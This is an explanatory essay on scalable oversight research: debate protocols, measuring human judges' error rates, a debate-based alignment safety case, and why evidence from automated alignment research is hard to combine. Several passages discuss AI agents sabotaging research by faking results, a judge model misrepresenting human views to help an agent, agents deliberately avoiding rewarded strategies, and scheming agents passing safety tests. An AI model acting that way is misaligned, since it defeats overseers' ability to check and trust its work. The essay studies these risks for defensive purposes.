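Even a protocol that beats every baseline may be much less reliable than an oracle. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that improvement in a judge's accuracy over a baseline is the wrong measure for alignment. Beth Barnes's standard, that debate should give the right answer very reliably, is closer to what the oracle assumption requires.

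Testing that standard takes many questions. If a protocol answers *n* randomly chosen questions without a mistake, an overseer can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. A perfect score on 100 questions, the number Bowman and colleagues used in each condition, would rule out only error rates above 3 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 questions without a mistake. The result would still apply only to the kind of questions sampled, and debaters may later learn to steer judges towards other kinds.

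The proportion of flawed answers in the test also matters. In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues, the model was wrong a quarter of the time, but an auditor of a real system might see thousands of sound results for every flawed one. The *Cognitive Science* research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that people find it hard to stay attentive when flaws are rare, so a test with many flawed answers may make them look more reliable than they would be in a real audit. The agenda also asks whether giving judges more time, letting them discuss their answers or weighting their votes by confidence helps. It lists testing prover-estimator debate with people as an open task.

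### Estimating an error rate without an answer key

Irving's protocol for systematic errors needs a value for ε, the share of human answers that one debater may overwrite. He first suggested estimating it by comparing the usual judges with a better-resourced team.

Suppose both groups answer the same yes-or-no questions. The usual judges are wrong on a share ε of them, the better team on a share *t*, and both on a share *s*. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is

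D = ε + t − 2s.

If the judges are wrong on 10 per cent of questions and the team on 6 per cent, and the judges share all the team's mistakes, D is only 4 per cent. An overseer who used the team's answers as a key would set ε at 4 per cent when it should be 10. Agreement can't put an upper limit on ε, because two groups that make identical mistakes never disagree. Disagreement does show that at least one group has an error rate of D/2 or more.

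Specialists who can't answer a question may still be able to rule out some of the options. A cardiologist, for example, might not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses judgements like this to evaluate models without knowing the right answers. In a simple case, each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that answers wrongly will pick the ruled-out option a third of the time, so if it does this on 5 per cent of questions, it is wrong on about 15 per cent. This estimate will be too low if the experts share a misconception with the model, because they will never rule out the wrong option that they and the model both believe.

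An overseer can also plant errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests asking an AI agent to hide mistakes in a set of research papers and checking whether AI-assisted reviewers find them. If they find 45 out of 50, they will probably catch around 90 per cent of similar mistakes, but the test doesn't measure how well they catch kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant. The paper also suggests using finished research projects that are too recent to be in a model's training data, since their results are already known.

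Irving's other suggestion, raising ε until the system stops being useful, doesn't measure people's errors. Suppose a developer needs answers to 200 research questions, and the honest debater can win on 180 when ε is 1 per cent, 150 when it is 5 per cent, and 20 when it is 10 per cent. The developer would probably choose about 5 per cent, but would still need separate evidence that people are wrong on no more than 5 per cent of the relevant questions.

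### The assumption in a safety case

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step from evidence that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that is somewhat more capable than people and does research inside an AI company. The main danger it considers is sabotage, such as faked results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the datacentre.

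The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps this share small.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The second claim depends on human judgement. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so the developer argues that debate gives nearly the same results as a full procedure, M, and that M's results are mostly true. In M, judges consider every branch of the argument. For M's results to be true, arguments of this form must lead to the truth, small errors must not overturn the conclusion (the stability condition), and the judges must answer accurately. In the sketch, a model simulates the human judges, so the developer has to show that people make few systematic errors and that the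 simulation adds few of its own.

The proposed evidence about people comes from trial debates, including some on subjects such as mathematics where researchers can check the answers. Buhl and her co-authors warn that this evidence could fall short because people who judge mathematics well may judge other subjects badly, they may have biases that nobody has thought to look for, and nobody knows how low their error rate needs to be. The main worry about the simulation is that the judge model might deliberately misrepresent people's views, perhaps to help the agent. The developer could try to show that the judge model is unable to do this.

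An error rate that is too high would also undermine the fourth claim. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, and sabotage would require at least 50 bad ones. If 1 per cent of its actions are bad, the expected number is ten, well below 50. If a blind spot in the judges lets that rate rise to 6 per cent, the expected number is 60, and the sketch assumes the agent would use those actions in the most harmful way.

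The company would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing each debate, it would pass five debates one time in 100,000. But a paper that exploits a systematic error in human judgement could pass all five as easily as one.

Buhl and her co-authors expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. The first claim has a large gap too, because nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward. They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. The argument also applies only where serious harm would require many errors, and they doubt this will hold for the most dangerous systems.

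*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life, whereas work on alignment has mostly treated it as a justification prepared after development. For debate, managing hazards this way would include remeasuring the judges' errors whenever further training changes how the debaters argue.

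### Evidence that can fail all at once

Buhl and her co-authors hoped that several independent arguments could together make a decent safety case even if each one was flawed. A year later, in May 2026, three of the four wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* with Aleksandr Bowkis, which explains why this is difficult. They consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research into whether the next generation of agents is safe. They argue that this plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

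Their first reason is that many tasks in alignment research have no clear criteria for success and are ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can sometimes judge well without clear criteria. For example, they can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to explain how. It is much harder to judge what an honesty test implies about how an agent will behave when it could do serious harm. Researchers can't safely give it the chance to do so, so they have to rely on indirect measures and interpret the results.

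Scientists have often been wrong about such things. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and then special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Later experiments can correct a mistake in physics, but a mistaken verdict that an agent is safe could lead to a catastrophe before anyone discovers the error.

Splitting the assessment into subtasks doesn't avoid these judgements, because some subtasks will still require them. Bowkis and his co-authors accept that splitting helps if people judge the subtasks better than the whole, but they consider whether people do so an open question. Training on human approval makes assessment harder, because the mistakes that survive it are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents can also produce far more research than people can read, and *Comprehension Audits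 to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports finding no literature on how to scale human oversight to that volume.

The second reason is that an assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is right. Suppose ten papers each report a favourable test result for the next agent. Each test has a 90 per cent chance of a favourable result if the agent isn't scheming and a 30 per cent chance if it is. Someone who starts with even odds and treats the ten results as independent will put the chance of scheming at one in 59,050. Now suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how agents behave. The theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, in which case a scheming agent is as likely to pass each test as one that isn't scheming. The chance of scheming is then about one in 11, and it would still be about one in 11 after a thousand more favourable papers based on the same theory.

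Existing protocols don't solve this problem because they mostly treat aggregation as easy. In debate, the subclaims form a deductive argument, so if they are all true, the conclusion is too. But in a safety assessment, each subtask returns a probability, and to combine these the overseer has to know how the uncertainties are related. Groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them seem to. The relationships can also change suddenly, for instance if a new agent gains an ability that many of the papers assumed it wouldn't have. An overseer could base the assessment on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them.

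As one remedy, Bowkis and his co-authors propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, scored by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. They also propose borrowing Bayesian networks from safety engineering to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. An overseer could also assume the worst about this dependence. If each of ten papers has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten are misleading is at most 10 per cent, however they are related. Using this upper bound prevents overconfidence, but it means ten papers provide no more assurance than one.

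The best reply comes from Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), published a year before the paper. It argues that much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Later results offer some support. In Anthropic's trial of automated fixes, for example, Claude improved the benchmark scores for all ten categories of alignment failure without making the models less capable. A reviewer can see that a score went up without being able to invent the fix. Defenders could extend this reply to aggregation by trying all ten tests on models with a deliberately implanted fault. If nine of the tests miss the same fault, they don't provide nine independent pieces of evidence.

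A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that progress in AI capabilities eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, while only fallible human judgement can evaluate alignment. The objection seems too strong for experiments with a clear score, but someone still has to decide whether results from existing models, or models with implanted faults, will hold for a more capable one. Carlsmith considers evaluation a particular problem for research that nobody can test empirically or check by formal methods. His argument therefore gives good reason to trust delegates with individual experiments, but much less reason to trust them with the overall assessment, which has to be right before anyone has seen the new agent in use.
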